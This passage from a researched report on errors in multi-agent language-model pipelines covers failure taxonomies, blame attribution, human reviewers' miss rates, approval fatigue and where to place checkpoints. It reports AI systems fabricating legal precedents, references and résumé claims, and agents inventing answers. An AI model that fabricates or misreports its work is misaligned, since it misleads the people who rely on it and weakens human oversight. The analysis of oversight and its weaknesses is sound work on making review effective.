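These scores probably understate how well the models would do on everyday failures. Liu and colleagues removed every run on which four language models agreed about both the verdict and the responsible step, so the easy cases are missing. People also found the remaining runs difficult. The annotators agreed on the responsible step in 77.9% of cases before discussing their differences. They worked from language models' suggestions, which may have influenced what they noticed.

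### What kinds of failure are common

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied which failures occur most often. They read logs from multi-agent systems, developed a list of 14 failure modes called MAST, and applied it to 1,642 logs. Three people who labelled 15 logs had a reported agreement of 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A language model labelled the 1,642 logs, and its agreement with people was 0.77.

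System design problems, such as ignoring the task's requirements or repeating finished steps, made up 44.2% of the failures. Another 32.3% were misalignment between agents, such as failing to ask for clarification or ignoring another agent's message. The remaining 23.5% were verification problems, in which the system stopped too early, didn't check its work, or checked it incorrectly.

An agent can repeat a finished step at any point in a pipeline, so these groups do not correspond to the pipeline's beginning, middle and end. MAST also records the failures in a log without testing which one was decisive. If a weak reviewer approves a report based on the wrong accounts, the log contains a verification failure, but an earlier error put the wrong accounts into the report.

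Less than 1% of the failures involved an agent withholding information. This seems low given how much accuracy Bu and colleagues' pipelines lost in handoffs. The systems in MAST often let agents share a conversation, which may make such losses rarer. A missing sentence is also harder to notice in a log than a repeated step.

### First errors in plans for disaster response

*DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter procedure. It gave language models 233 tasks that each required a plan using some of 26 tools, such as programs that predict flood depth or assess damage to buildings. Each plan had to name the tools, their order, and which output each one would use as input. The study tested fourteen models, each with five prompting methods, and 8,523 of the 16,310 plans differed from the reference plan.

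For each failed plan, a program identified the first departure from the reference. With four of the five methods, the first departure was a wrong tool in 50% to 58% of failures. Wrong inputs or outputs came next, at about 29% to 35%. The tools were easy to confuse. For example, one detects objects in fog and another detects them in low light. The register similarly lists several sets of accounts for one company.

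Longer plans failed much more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the test, was nearly perfect on one-step plans but right on only 53% to 61% of four-step plans, depending on the method. If "nearly perfect" means 98%, four equally reliable, independent steps would all succeed about 92% of the time. Either the steps in longer plans are harder, or connecting them adds errors.

The first departure from a reference is not always a decisive error. The researchers compared plans without running the tools, and a different plan that might have worked still counted as a failure. They also sorted the first errors by kind, which doesn't show how early in a plan those errors tend to occur.

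### Planners, executors and critics

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) followed answers through a pipeline stage by stage. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor solved the question with the planner's answer in view, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak tested eight arrangements of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model on 673 questions. All three roles received the original question, so the pipeline re-grounded at every stage.

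The planner's error rate depended heavily on the model and the task. Gemini's plans were wrong 0.8% of the time on programming questions, while GPT-4o's were wrong 40.5% of the time on AGIEval, a set of standardised exam questions.

Barrak also reports how often each model repaired or spoiled the previous answer. Those percentages match whole numbers of runs on AGIEval, and adding up the runs reproduces the pipelines' final accuracy. The table shows the totals for all eight arrangements.

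| Stage | Wrong answers received | Repaired | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | – | – | – | 377 of 2,104 |
| Executor | 377 | 101 | 11 | 287 |
| Critic | 287 | 78 | 19 | 228 |

Executors and critics each corrected about 27% of the wrong answers they received and made about 1% or less of the right ones wrong. In the earlier formula for correction, *c* is therefore about 0.27 and *e* about 0.01. Together, the two stages reduced the share of wrong answers from 17.9% to 10.8%.

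The averages combine very different results for different models. As an executor, Claude repaired roughly half of the wrong plans it received, compared with about 14% for Gemini and 8% for GPT-4o. Part of the gap arises because Gemini mostly received its own plans, and a model may well repeat a mistake it has already made.

Barrak concludes that the planner has the greatest influence, and that its error rate is the strongest predictor of failure. That conclusion depends partly on how the study assigns blame. If all three roles give a wrong answer, the study blames the planner by default. This rule applies to at least 198 of the 228 failures on AGIEval (87%). But all three models could get a hard question wrong even if none of them misled the others. A counterfactual test would give the executor a correct plan and check whether it then succeeded.

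Two of the arrangements come close to such a test because they use the same three models in opposite orders. With GPT-4o as planner, Claude as executor and Gemini as critic, the pipeline answered 90.9% of the AGIEval questions correctly. With Gemini as planner and GPT-4o as critic, it answered 92.4% correctly. The weaker planner was wrong more than five times as often as the other, yet final accuracy differed by only 1.5 percentage points. The difference was 3.2 points on a set of logic questions and zero on the programming questions.

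A bad start therefore did limited damage when strong later stages, unlike the Norvale analyst, could see the original material.

### Do early stages dominate?

Singh and Pawar cite AgentHallu as confirmation that early errors dominate later failures. But Liu and colleagues deliberately balanced the kinds of error in AgentHallu, so its proportions of planning, retrieval and reasoning errors are a poor guide to how common each is in practice.

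Blaming each failure on the earliest error makes early stages look worse than they are. Suppose that each of five stages has a 20% chance of making a fatal mistake, independently of the others. At least one stage makes such a mistake in 67% of runs. The first stage is blamed for 30% of those failures (0.2/0.67) and the last for only 12%, because the last is blamed only when the other four have made no mistake. A study would have to find a larger imbalance than this to show that early stages really are more error-prone.

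The instructions to annotators can have the same effect. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) instructs the model that judges failed runs to "find the FIRST failure - the terminal error is only a symptom". The model looks for the first point where the agent departed from what an ideal agent would have done. Nearly every long run contains such a departure near the start, and many of them are harmless. As a sensible safeguard, the instructions still treat a broken tool or a faulty grader as the cause even if the agent then handled it clumsily.

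An early error can affect more later stages but, as the formula for correction showed, more stages might also repair it. Some studies suggest that errors near the end of the run matter more. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that diagnose faults and found that incorrect verification distinguished failed runs from successful ones better than any other failure mode.

| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
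|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Faulty checks and wrong answers should be strongly associated, because a run that ends in a wrong answer has usually passed a check that should have stopped it. The error may still have come from an earlier stage, and the checker may only have failed to catch it. Half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs also contained a faulty check, which evidently did no harm.

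The same failure can be traced to an early or a late stage, depending on what the annotator is asked to find. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline that settled on a confident probability even though its upstream stages had supplied little substantive evidence. The paper classifies this as inadequate checking, because no later stage examined the evidence. An annotator asked to find the first failure would probably have blamed the stage that gathered the evidence.

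Studies of deep-research agents, which search for sources over many steps and then write an answer, help separate these possibilities. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) uses a language model to find the earliest error that made each answer fail, but it treats two kinds of failure separately. The first is when the search finds nothing and the agent truthfully reports that it has no answer. The second is when the agent fabricates an answer even though the model finds no error in the research. These fabrications are failures of synthesis, the step that turns findings into a conclusion, and better retrieval would not have prevented them.

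Of the 82 retrieval errors in AgentHallu, 18 came from a badly aimed query, 18 from collecting incorrect material, and 46 from misrepresenting what the agent had found when summarizing it. The selection of runs influenced these numbers, but they are a reason to check what an agent did with a document as well as which document it opened.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than early dominance, namely that early errors are especially dangerous in pipelines whose later stages have no access to the source. When later stages do have access, the danger depends largely on how well they correct mistakes.

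### Two failures outside the laboratory

Companies rarely publish the logs of a failed pipeline, so the best-documented cases tend to be those that reached a court. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer in New York used ChatGPT to find precedents for a passenger's injury claim against an airline, and it supplied decisions that did not exist. A colleague signed the resulting brief and filed it in March 2023 without reading the cases. The airline's lawyers said they couldn't find most of them. When the court asked for copies, the two lawyers submitted texts that ChatGPT had also made up.

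In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm. The judge had questioned both lawyers, so the written decision describes each step. The fabricated research was the decisive error, the colleague's signature was the last chance to catch it before filing, and the airline's failed search was the first visible symptom. The case involved one chatbot and two people rather than a chain of agents, but the brief passed through them much as the Norvale figures passed through the pipeline, with each person relying on the previous step without opening the source.

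A consulting report for the Australian government is closer to the business pipelines described here, but the public knows much less about how its errors arose. In 2025, under a contract worth about A$440,000, Deloitte reviewed the employment department's system for penalising jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the report, a university researcher noticed references to academic works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

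The corrected version, which the department published in October 2025, discloses that Deloitte had used a set of tools based on GPT-4o. It says they were meant to help assess whether the system's code matched the department's requirements, but it doesn't explain how the false references got into the text. A search tool might have returned them, a model might have invented them while writing, or a person might have pasted them in from somewhere else.

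The department said that the corrections left the recommendations unchanged. If so, the false references were serious errors, but they didn't determine the report's advice. An outsider can't test this, because doing so would require the intermediate drafts and messages, and a way to rerun the analysis without the invented sources.

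## How well people catch errors in agents' output

The lawyer who signed the *Avianca* brief did not look up the cases it cited, so the invented ones reached the court. People who do check an AI system's work also miss many of its errors, and several experiments since 2025 have measured how many.

### The reviewer as a detector

Like a smoke alarm, a human reviewer has a *hit rate*, the share of wrong reports that the reviewer stops, and a *false-alarm rate*, the share of right reports that the reviewer stops needlessly. Each review also takes paid time. Suppose a fraction *q* of reports are wrong, the hit rate is *h*, the false-alarm rate is *f*, and one review costs *k*. If an error that gets through costs *L* and a needless stop costs *F*, each review is worth on average

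*qhL* − (1 − *q*)*fF* − *k*

For example, suppose 5% of a pipeline's supplier recommendations are wrong and acting on a wrong one costs €100,000. A manager reviews every recommendation and stops a third of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones. Each review costs €100 in working time, and each needless stop costs €2,000. Review saves about €1,380 per recommendation on average. If acting on a wrong recommendation costs only €10,000, the same review loses about €120 per recommendation. In both cases, only 15% of the recommendations the manager stops are wrong, which may tempt the manager to stop fewer.

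*Counting the Bandages* (2026) makes a similar calculation for drafts that quote figures from financial statements. Looking up one figure takes 3 minutes, and an error that gets through takes up 10 hours. Checking every line takes 27 minutes, so it saves time overall only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. An AI reviewer allowed a single lookup caught 32% of the planted errors, because it often chose the right line to check. At that rate, a single lookup saves time once about 1.6% of drafts contain an error. The experiment did not test people, who may be better or worse at choosing which line to check.

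### Three reasons for a miss

Suppose the purchasing manager approves the recommendation to drop Norvale. If the manager saw only the final message, the cause was a lack of evidence, since nothing in that message looks wrong. If the 2025 accounts were attached but this was the sixtieth approval of the day, the cause may have been fatigue. If the manager read the accounts, saw that profit had risen, and still deferred to the pipeline, the cause was *automation bias*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, defines this as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information.

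Attaching the source helps when reviewers lack evidence, and sending them fewer requests helps when they are tired, but neither is sure to help a reviewer who trusts the machine over the document. These causes of missed errors also overlap. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in 2010 that over-reliance on automation comes from how people divide their attention, and that people skip their own checks most often when they are overloaded.

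*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that comes close to isolating automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists examined and rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

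### Doctors with faulty drafts and faulty advice

In 2025 Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary-care doctors 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor addressed all four. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed the drafts were trustworthy.

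The doctors caught about a quarter to a third of omissions and a similar share of false statements, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, according to epocrates, a medical reference service, so in roughly a quarter of cases a doctor changed the draft but left the error in it. It is unclear from these accounts whether the doctors could open the patients' records, so they may have missed some errors because they lacked the evidence to spot them.

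*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. The 44 doctors in the trial had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional references as well as ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

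Doctors with faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. If the planted errors did no harm in the three cases with sound advice, the gap in correct first-choice diagnoses was about 29 points in the other three. The effect on doctors who read the advice may have been larger, because NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

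### Programmers who could inspect everything

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. The code passed the automatic tests, but the instructions warned that those tests covered only basic functions. The programmers could read the requirements and the code, run their own examples, and question the agent. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

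In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the defect, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The table shows the programmers' progress on the hidden defects in each of two rounds.

| Step | First round (36 defects) | Second round (35 defects) |
|---|---|---|
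| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it (including two by another route) | 10 | 18 |

Almost everyone checked something, so a record that a reviewer ran tests and asked questions would be weak evidence that the review worked. Reviewers missed defects most often because their checks were too general to expose them. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

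These results come from short exercises with little at stake, and one participant admitted to trying less hard for that reason. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial checking tasks like these. People may check more carefully when their own money or patients are involved, or less carefully when they have other work to do.

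### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and warns of *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the rate was 97% by August 2026. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe.

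Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. During each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request never ran anything harmful. The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue can explain that decline, but not why the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session.

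An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had blocked six of the 116 it let through, so combining the two would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%. Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with this classifier, and the testers had no projects of their own to protect. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

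Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans presented for their approval, compared with 3% of single commands. This suggests that people pay closer attention to a few substantial questions than to many small ones, although plans may just contain more to disagree with.

### Why people miss rare errors more often

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%. Researchers have also found this *low-prevalence effect* in radiologists and airport baggage screeners. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the real rate of targets in cancer screening and baggage checks well below 1%.

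It is partly reasonable for reviewers to miss more errors when errors are rare. Suppose an odd phrase is ten times as common in wrong reports as in right ones. If half of all reports are wrong, a report with that phrase has a 91% chance of being wrong. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is 9%, and a busy reviewer may sensibly let it pass. People also find it harder to concentrate when targets are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches with targets in 10% and 50% of trials and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

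Improving a pipeline can therefore make its reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain. The improvement is still worthwhile. In Wolfe's experiment, missed targets fell from 3.5% of all images to 0.3%. But a reviewer who caught 93% of errors in a poor system may catch a smaller share in a good one.

Searching images is different from reading reports, but Dissanayake and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second group included six people, so this is weak evidence at most.

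### How a second reviewer can lower the first one's effort

Two reviewers can catch fewer errors than one if each relies on the other. If each catches 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84%. But if each relaxes and catches only 35%, together they catch 58%, fewer than one careful reviewer would alone. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) examines why more guards at nuclear facilities may similarly produce less security. One reason is that guards may shirk because they expect others to be watching.

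Sagan also warned of common-mode errors, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once. In an agent pipeline, two managers who read the same misleading summary can make the same mistake, as correlated automatic checkers do. He warned too of overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they feel protected. For example, a company might let the pipeline handle larger contracts because two people sign off on each one.

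Replying to Sagan in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agreed that guards, unlike spare parts, affect one another's performance. Bunn extended the point to virtually any safety-critical task that an organisation assigns to several people. Neither work measured people reviewing AI output, but a builder can reduce the temptation to shirk by giving reviewers different jobs. One could open the register and confirm the year of Norvale's accounts, while the other judges whether the evidence justifies ending the contract. Hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second would also help.

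### What to show the reviewer

Showing the source passage beside each claim seems the natural way to supply missing evidence. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 doctors in dermatology in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answers with the cited sources, judged whether the sources supported those answers, and could revise their own. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

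The citations also made some wrong answers more persuasive. When a doctor was right and the system was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the system, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so the questions that had them may also have been harder. Still, the pattern fits the Norvale case, in which a link to the 2022 accounts would confirm the profit of €4.2 million exactly.

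Other ways of displaying evidence have had mixed results. *HoT* (2025) found that highlighting the supporting facts helped people check answers about 15 seconds faster, but also made them more likely to accept the answers. In *PaperTrail* (2026), a study with 26 researchers, matching each claim to its evidence lowered participants' trust in the AI's text, but they edited it about as much as they did with ordinary citations. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm of biased AI advice.

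*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out that a citation gives access to a source but doesn't show which claims are likely to be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tried to direct people's attention better in three small studies of an agent that searches the web. In the first, the agent had to price family visits to an aquarium. In six runs it couldn't find the youth price and estimated one, and only three of the six participants noticed.

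The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants spotted 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when shown a cited text, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

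In the third study, each of twelve people checked some answers with the original display and others with a new one built around the requirements and assumptions. Overall accuracy was 73% with the original and 77% with the new display, a difference the researchers do not consider meaningful. Their figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that accuracy rose slightly because they rejected two fewer right answers with the new one. The new display saved time, but when people missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the original.

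A list of assumptions still seems worth trying for Norvale, because the assumption that failed was "these are the latest accounts". The list should show that assumption as an open question, since putting a green tick beside it could do more harm than omitting it.

### When to ask, and which items to send

Reviewers may be less easily swayed if they record their own judgment before seeing the agent's answer. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* describes research on software that marks suspicious areas in medical images. Clinicians in that research over-relied on the marks more when the marks appeared immediately than when they appeared after the clinician's first decision. The order doesn't always matter so much. *AI Consilium* reports a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. In Chanda's study,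 the doctors answered before seeing the AI's answer, and many still gave up right answers.

Forming a judgment before reading an agent's output can mean doing the whole task twice, which removes much of the benefit of using agents. A quicker version is to find one fact first. Before opening the Norvale report, the manager could look up the company's latest operating profit and write it down with its year. That would take a few minutes and expose the error.

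Seeding, or planting known errors among the real items, measures how well a review works. Suppose a reviewer catches 20 of 40 planted errors and also finds 15 real ones. If the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, there were about 30 real errors and 15 remain. Seeding also makes errors less rare, which could help because people miss more errors when errors are rare. However, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, which tests a form of this method, describes that effect as stubborn. Telling reviewers what they missed may also help. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* saw their results between rounds, and their success rate rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain some of that. A builder who seeds errors into a pipeline has to make sure that nobody acts on them.

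Thoroughly checking a random sample is better for finding out whether a pipeline has a problem than for catching every wrong report. If 5% of reports are wrong, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if the manager checks one report in ten, about nine in ten of the wrong ones go unchecked.

When people review only the items on which agents disagree or report low confidence, they concentrate on items where errors are more common, which should also reduce the low-prevalence effect. But reviewers never see the errors on which agents agree and report high confidence. Nobody would have reviewed the Norvale recommendation, for example, which was marked "Confidence: high".

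*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) uses a simulation of a US food-assistance programme to compare reviewing only the cases AI flags with continuing ordinary review as well. In its main scenario, AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and reviewers correct 80% of those, which fixes 64% of the detectable errors and none of the others. With the AI's detection rate lowered to 60%, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors when people reviewed only flagged cases, compared with 25 when ordinary review continued. Even with perfect detection, the numbers were 21 and 27. Reviewing the flagged items plus a random sample of the rest therefore seems safer than relying on flags alone.

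### Whether imperfect review is worth having

A reviewer who catches a third of errors can easily be worth the cost when errors are expensive, as in the €100,000 example. Reviewers also don't always defer to AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial of AI-assisted pathology in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Only 12 of those met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting the model's error. Diagnoses improved more often than they got worse.

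But a reviewer can also introduce errors. The counts that Chanda and colleagues report imply that their AI system was right in 87.5% of the doctors' decisions, while the doctors were right in 82.6% after seeing its answers. The doctors ended up with the right answer in 34% of the cases where the system was wrong, and with a wrong one in 10% of the cases where it was right. By the earlier formula for correction, review with those rates reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than about 24% of the time. The doctors still did better with the system than without it. The test used exam-style questions, and doctors in a real clinic may have information that the system lacks.

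Others object that approving agents' work can make people responsible for it without giving them control over it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs, so they need to supervise the agents as they work. Dissanayake and colleagues argue that a final approval step isn't enough to make a user meaningfully responsible, because the user may not understand the work well enough to judge it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that the usual summaries of an agent's steps create an "illusion of accountability".

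This objection is strongest when the approver lacks the sources, the time to check them or the authority to say no. A purchasing manager who must approve sixty recommendations a day by reading only their final sentences would be blamed for a bad one but have almost no chance of preventing it. A company can test for this by planting errors in the recommendations. If its managers catch only about 5% of them, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions, their approval mainly determines whom the company blames.

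## Where to place human checkpoints

A *human checkpoint* is a point where the pipeline waits for a person to inspect, correct or approve the work. Few companies can pay someone to read every message, so they have to choose which ones a person will read. Errors are easiest to recognise early, but an early check can't catch those that later stages have yet to make. A reviewer near the end could find both kinds, although by then the early errors may be harder to recognise and may have done irreversible damage.

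### What one check is worth

The earlier formula for the value of a review extends to a check after any stage *k*. Over a batch of runs, the check is worth

*Vₖ* = *Eₖ* × *dₖ* × *rₖ* × *Lₖ* − *Rₖ* − *Aₖ*

Here *E* is the number of runs that contain an error by that point, *d* is the chance that the checker detects the error, *r* is the share of detected errors that someone can still repair, and *L* is the average loss that a repair prevents. *R* is the cost of the reviews, and *A* is the cost of false alarms.

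Moving the check downstream raises *E*, because more stages can make mistakes before it, and tends to lower *d* unless the checker can open the sources. *r* drops sharply once the pipeline has done something irreversible, such as telling Norvale that its contract is over. *L* also shrinks, because a late repair means redoing more work.

The harm from a false alarm depends on whether the model then changes its answer. In Tanveer (2026), *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, a model solved 100 problems and reviewed its own answers. It rejected 35% of the correct ones, while a reviewer from another model family rejected 2%. The model ignored 15 of its own 18 false alarms, which did no harm, but in the other three cases it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. This was a small pilot with one combination of models.

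Automatic checks can take much less time than human review. Singh and Pawar found only one false alarm in 266 interventions by their number-matching gates, and all three gates together added about 0.9 seconds to a run. Where reference values exist, a builder can reasonably put such a gate at every handoff. Human reviewers' time is scarce, so placement matters most for their checks.

### Inspection on production lines

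Factories also have to decide where to place inspections. In *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (1964), Lindsay and Bishop looked for the cheapest way to inspect goods along a production line, counting the costs of both inspection and scrap. They varied both the location of the inspection points and the amount of inspection at each. The cheapest plan was, broadly, to inspect everything at some points and nothing at others. Only plans of this kind had to be compared, which left few enough for dynamic programming, which breaks a chain of decisions into smaller problems and solves them in turn.

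Early models of this kind assumed that inspectors never make mistakes. Eppen and Hurst dropped that assumption in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (1974). They found that each stage usually has one range of conditions in which inspection is worthwhile and another in which it isn't, though some cases are more complicated. *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* separates defects that the factory can repair from those it can't, much as *r* does in the formula above.

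The factory models depend on how often each stage causes a defect, which the builder of an agent pipeline rarely knows. Also, while a cracked housing stays cracked through later operations, even if paint hides the crack, an agent's error can change form at each handoff, and the chance of detecting it changes too.

### One check in 1,000 runs

Suppose a company runs 1,000 tasks through a pipeline with three stages (retrieval, analysis and writing) and can afford one check per task. Retrieval introduces errors in 5% of the tasks, or 50. Analysis introduces errors in 5% of the 950 still correct, or 47.5, and writing does so in 2% of the rest, or about 18. A checker detects 75.4% of errors made in the latest stage, 51.7% of those made one stage earlier, and 10.7% of those made two stages earlier.

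| Stage that made the error | Faulty runs | Found by a check after retrieval | Found by a check after analysis | Found by a check after writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 50 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 5.4 |
| Analysis | 47.5 | – | 35.8 | 24.6 |
| Writing | 18 | – | – | 13.6 |
| All | 115.5 | 38 | 62 | 44 |

Human reviewers find the most errors when they check after the analysis stage. Checking after retrieval misses every error introduced later, and retrieval errors are hardest to recognise once the writing stage is done.

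The detection rates come from Singh and Pawar's three gates, which were automatic and had reference values, so the rates are only illustrative. They also include, as misses, errors that had already disappeared from the text. The table below shows how the number of errors found while still repairable changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Check after retrieval | Check after analysis | Check after writing |
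|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 38 | 62 | 44 |
| Detection rates for errors still in the text (78%, 74% and 43%) | 39 | 74 | 71 |
| Writing spoils 5% of runs instead of 2% | 38 | 62 | 64 |
| The checker has the sources and detects 75.4% of errors of any age | 38 | 74 | 87 |
| The same, but half the errors found after writing are beyond repair | 38 | 74 | 44 |

The last position is best if the checker has the sources, unless the writing stage includes an irreversible step, so the middle position has no special merit. A builder who doesn't know each stage's error rate could reasonably start by finding out which steps can't be undone and what material the checker will be able to open.

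A check can cost more than the errors it finds. Suppose, as in the example of the manager's reviews, that each review costs €100 and that the reviewer needlessly stops a tenth of the correct runs, with each needless stop costing €2,000. A check after analysis then costs about €280,000 for 1,000 runs, or about €4,500 for each of the 62 errors it finds. A check after retrieval costs about €7,700 per error. If a typical error costs the company €3,000, neither check is worth having.

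The position of the checks matters less when there are two. If the checks miss errors independently, checking after analysis and after writing finds 84 errors, after retrieval and after analysis 80, and after retrieval and after writing 77. If the errors they miss overlap as much as possible, all three pairs find between 74 and 76.

### Checking the first handoff

Some losses at the start of a pipeline are permanent. *PARIS* (2026), which describes a pipeline for reviewing scientific literature, points out that if the search misses a study, the stage that writes the synthesis can't recover it. The finished text may still look right, because nothing in it shows that a study is missing. Early checks are therefore well suited to catching missed studies and wrongly chosen documents.

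Singh and Pawar's advice to invest in the first gate also supports checking early, but they planted every error just before that gate, so their experiment could hardly have supported choosing a different one. In the 1,000-run example, even a perfect check after retrieval would find only 50 of the 115 faulty runs.

*Human-Guided Agentic AI for Multimodal Clinical Prediction* (2026) offers some evidence on the value of early decisions. The researchers removed human choices from a medical prediction system one category at a time. Leaving out the patients' structured data lowered one accuracy score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.083. Replacing people's late adjustments to the models' settings with the agent's defaults lowered it by only 0.012. Removing the variables that people had designed, another early contribution, lowered it even less, by 0.006 to 0.008. The effect of a human decision evidently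 depended more on what the decision was than on how early people made it.

In *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, Takano (2026) placed a human checkpoint after the first stage of a pipeline built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. That stage rewrites a résumé to fit a job advertisement, and later stages use the rewritten résumé to write interview questions and comment on the answers. If it contains an invented certificate, the interviewer may ask about it.

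Takano reviewed 60 résumés against lists of what the candidates had done. The average number of unsupported claims and other alterations fell from 6.88 to 2.82 per résumé. The review removed all six invented identities, but it restored only 12 of 22 lost qualifiers, such as the word "basic" before a skill, and removed only 133 of 244 new unsupported claims.

In a separate set of 60 runs without a reviewer, Takano told the model not to add unsupported facts or strengthen existing ones. The résumés then averaged only 0.92 problems each and had no lost qualifications, though half still had at least one problem. A builder should therefore improve the instructions before paying for a reviewer, who can concentrate on the remaining problems. Takano was the only reviewer, and the reported results cover only the first stage, so they don't show how much the early check reduced later problems.

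### Checking after the handoff that loses most

A builder who knows that one handoff drops important information could place a human reviewer just after it, with the source and the shortened message side by side. Bu and colleagues found that re-grounding the stage after such a handoff worked better than re-grounding the stage before it. When the loss happened at the first handoff, both later stages came after it, and re-grounding either one helped about equally. The exact position of a checkpoint seems to matter less than whether it comes after the loss.

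These results come from models solving mathematics problems, so applying them to human reviewers is an inference. But the same reason applies, since a reviewer's correction to the retrieval agent's message has no effect if the summarizer then drops the year.

This placement is good for catching omissions and lost qualifications, which are easy to miss without both texts. Even with both, Takano's results suggest that a reviewer may overlook about half of the lost qualifications. A required field or a better instruction may be more reliable, and is cheaper.

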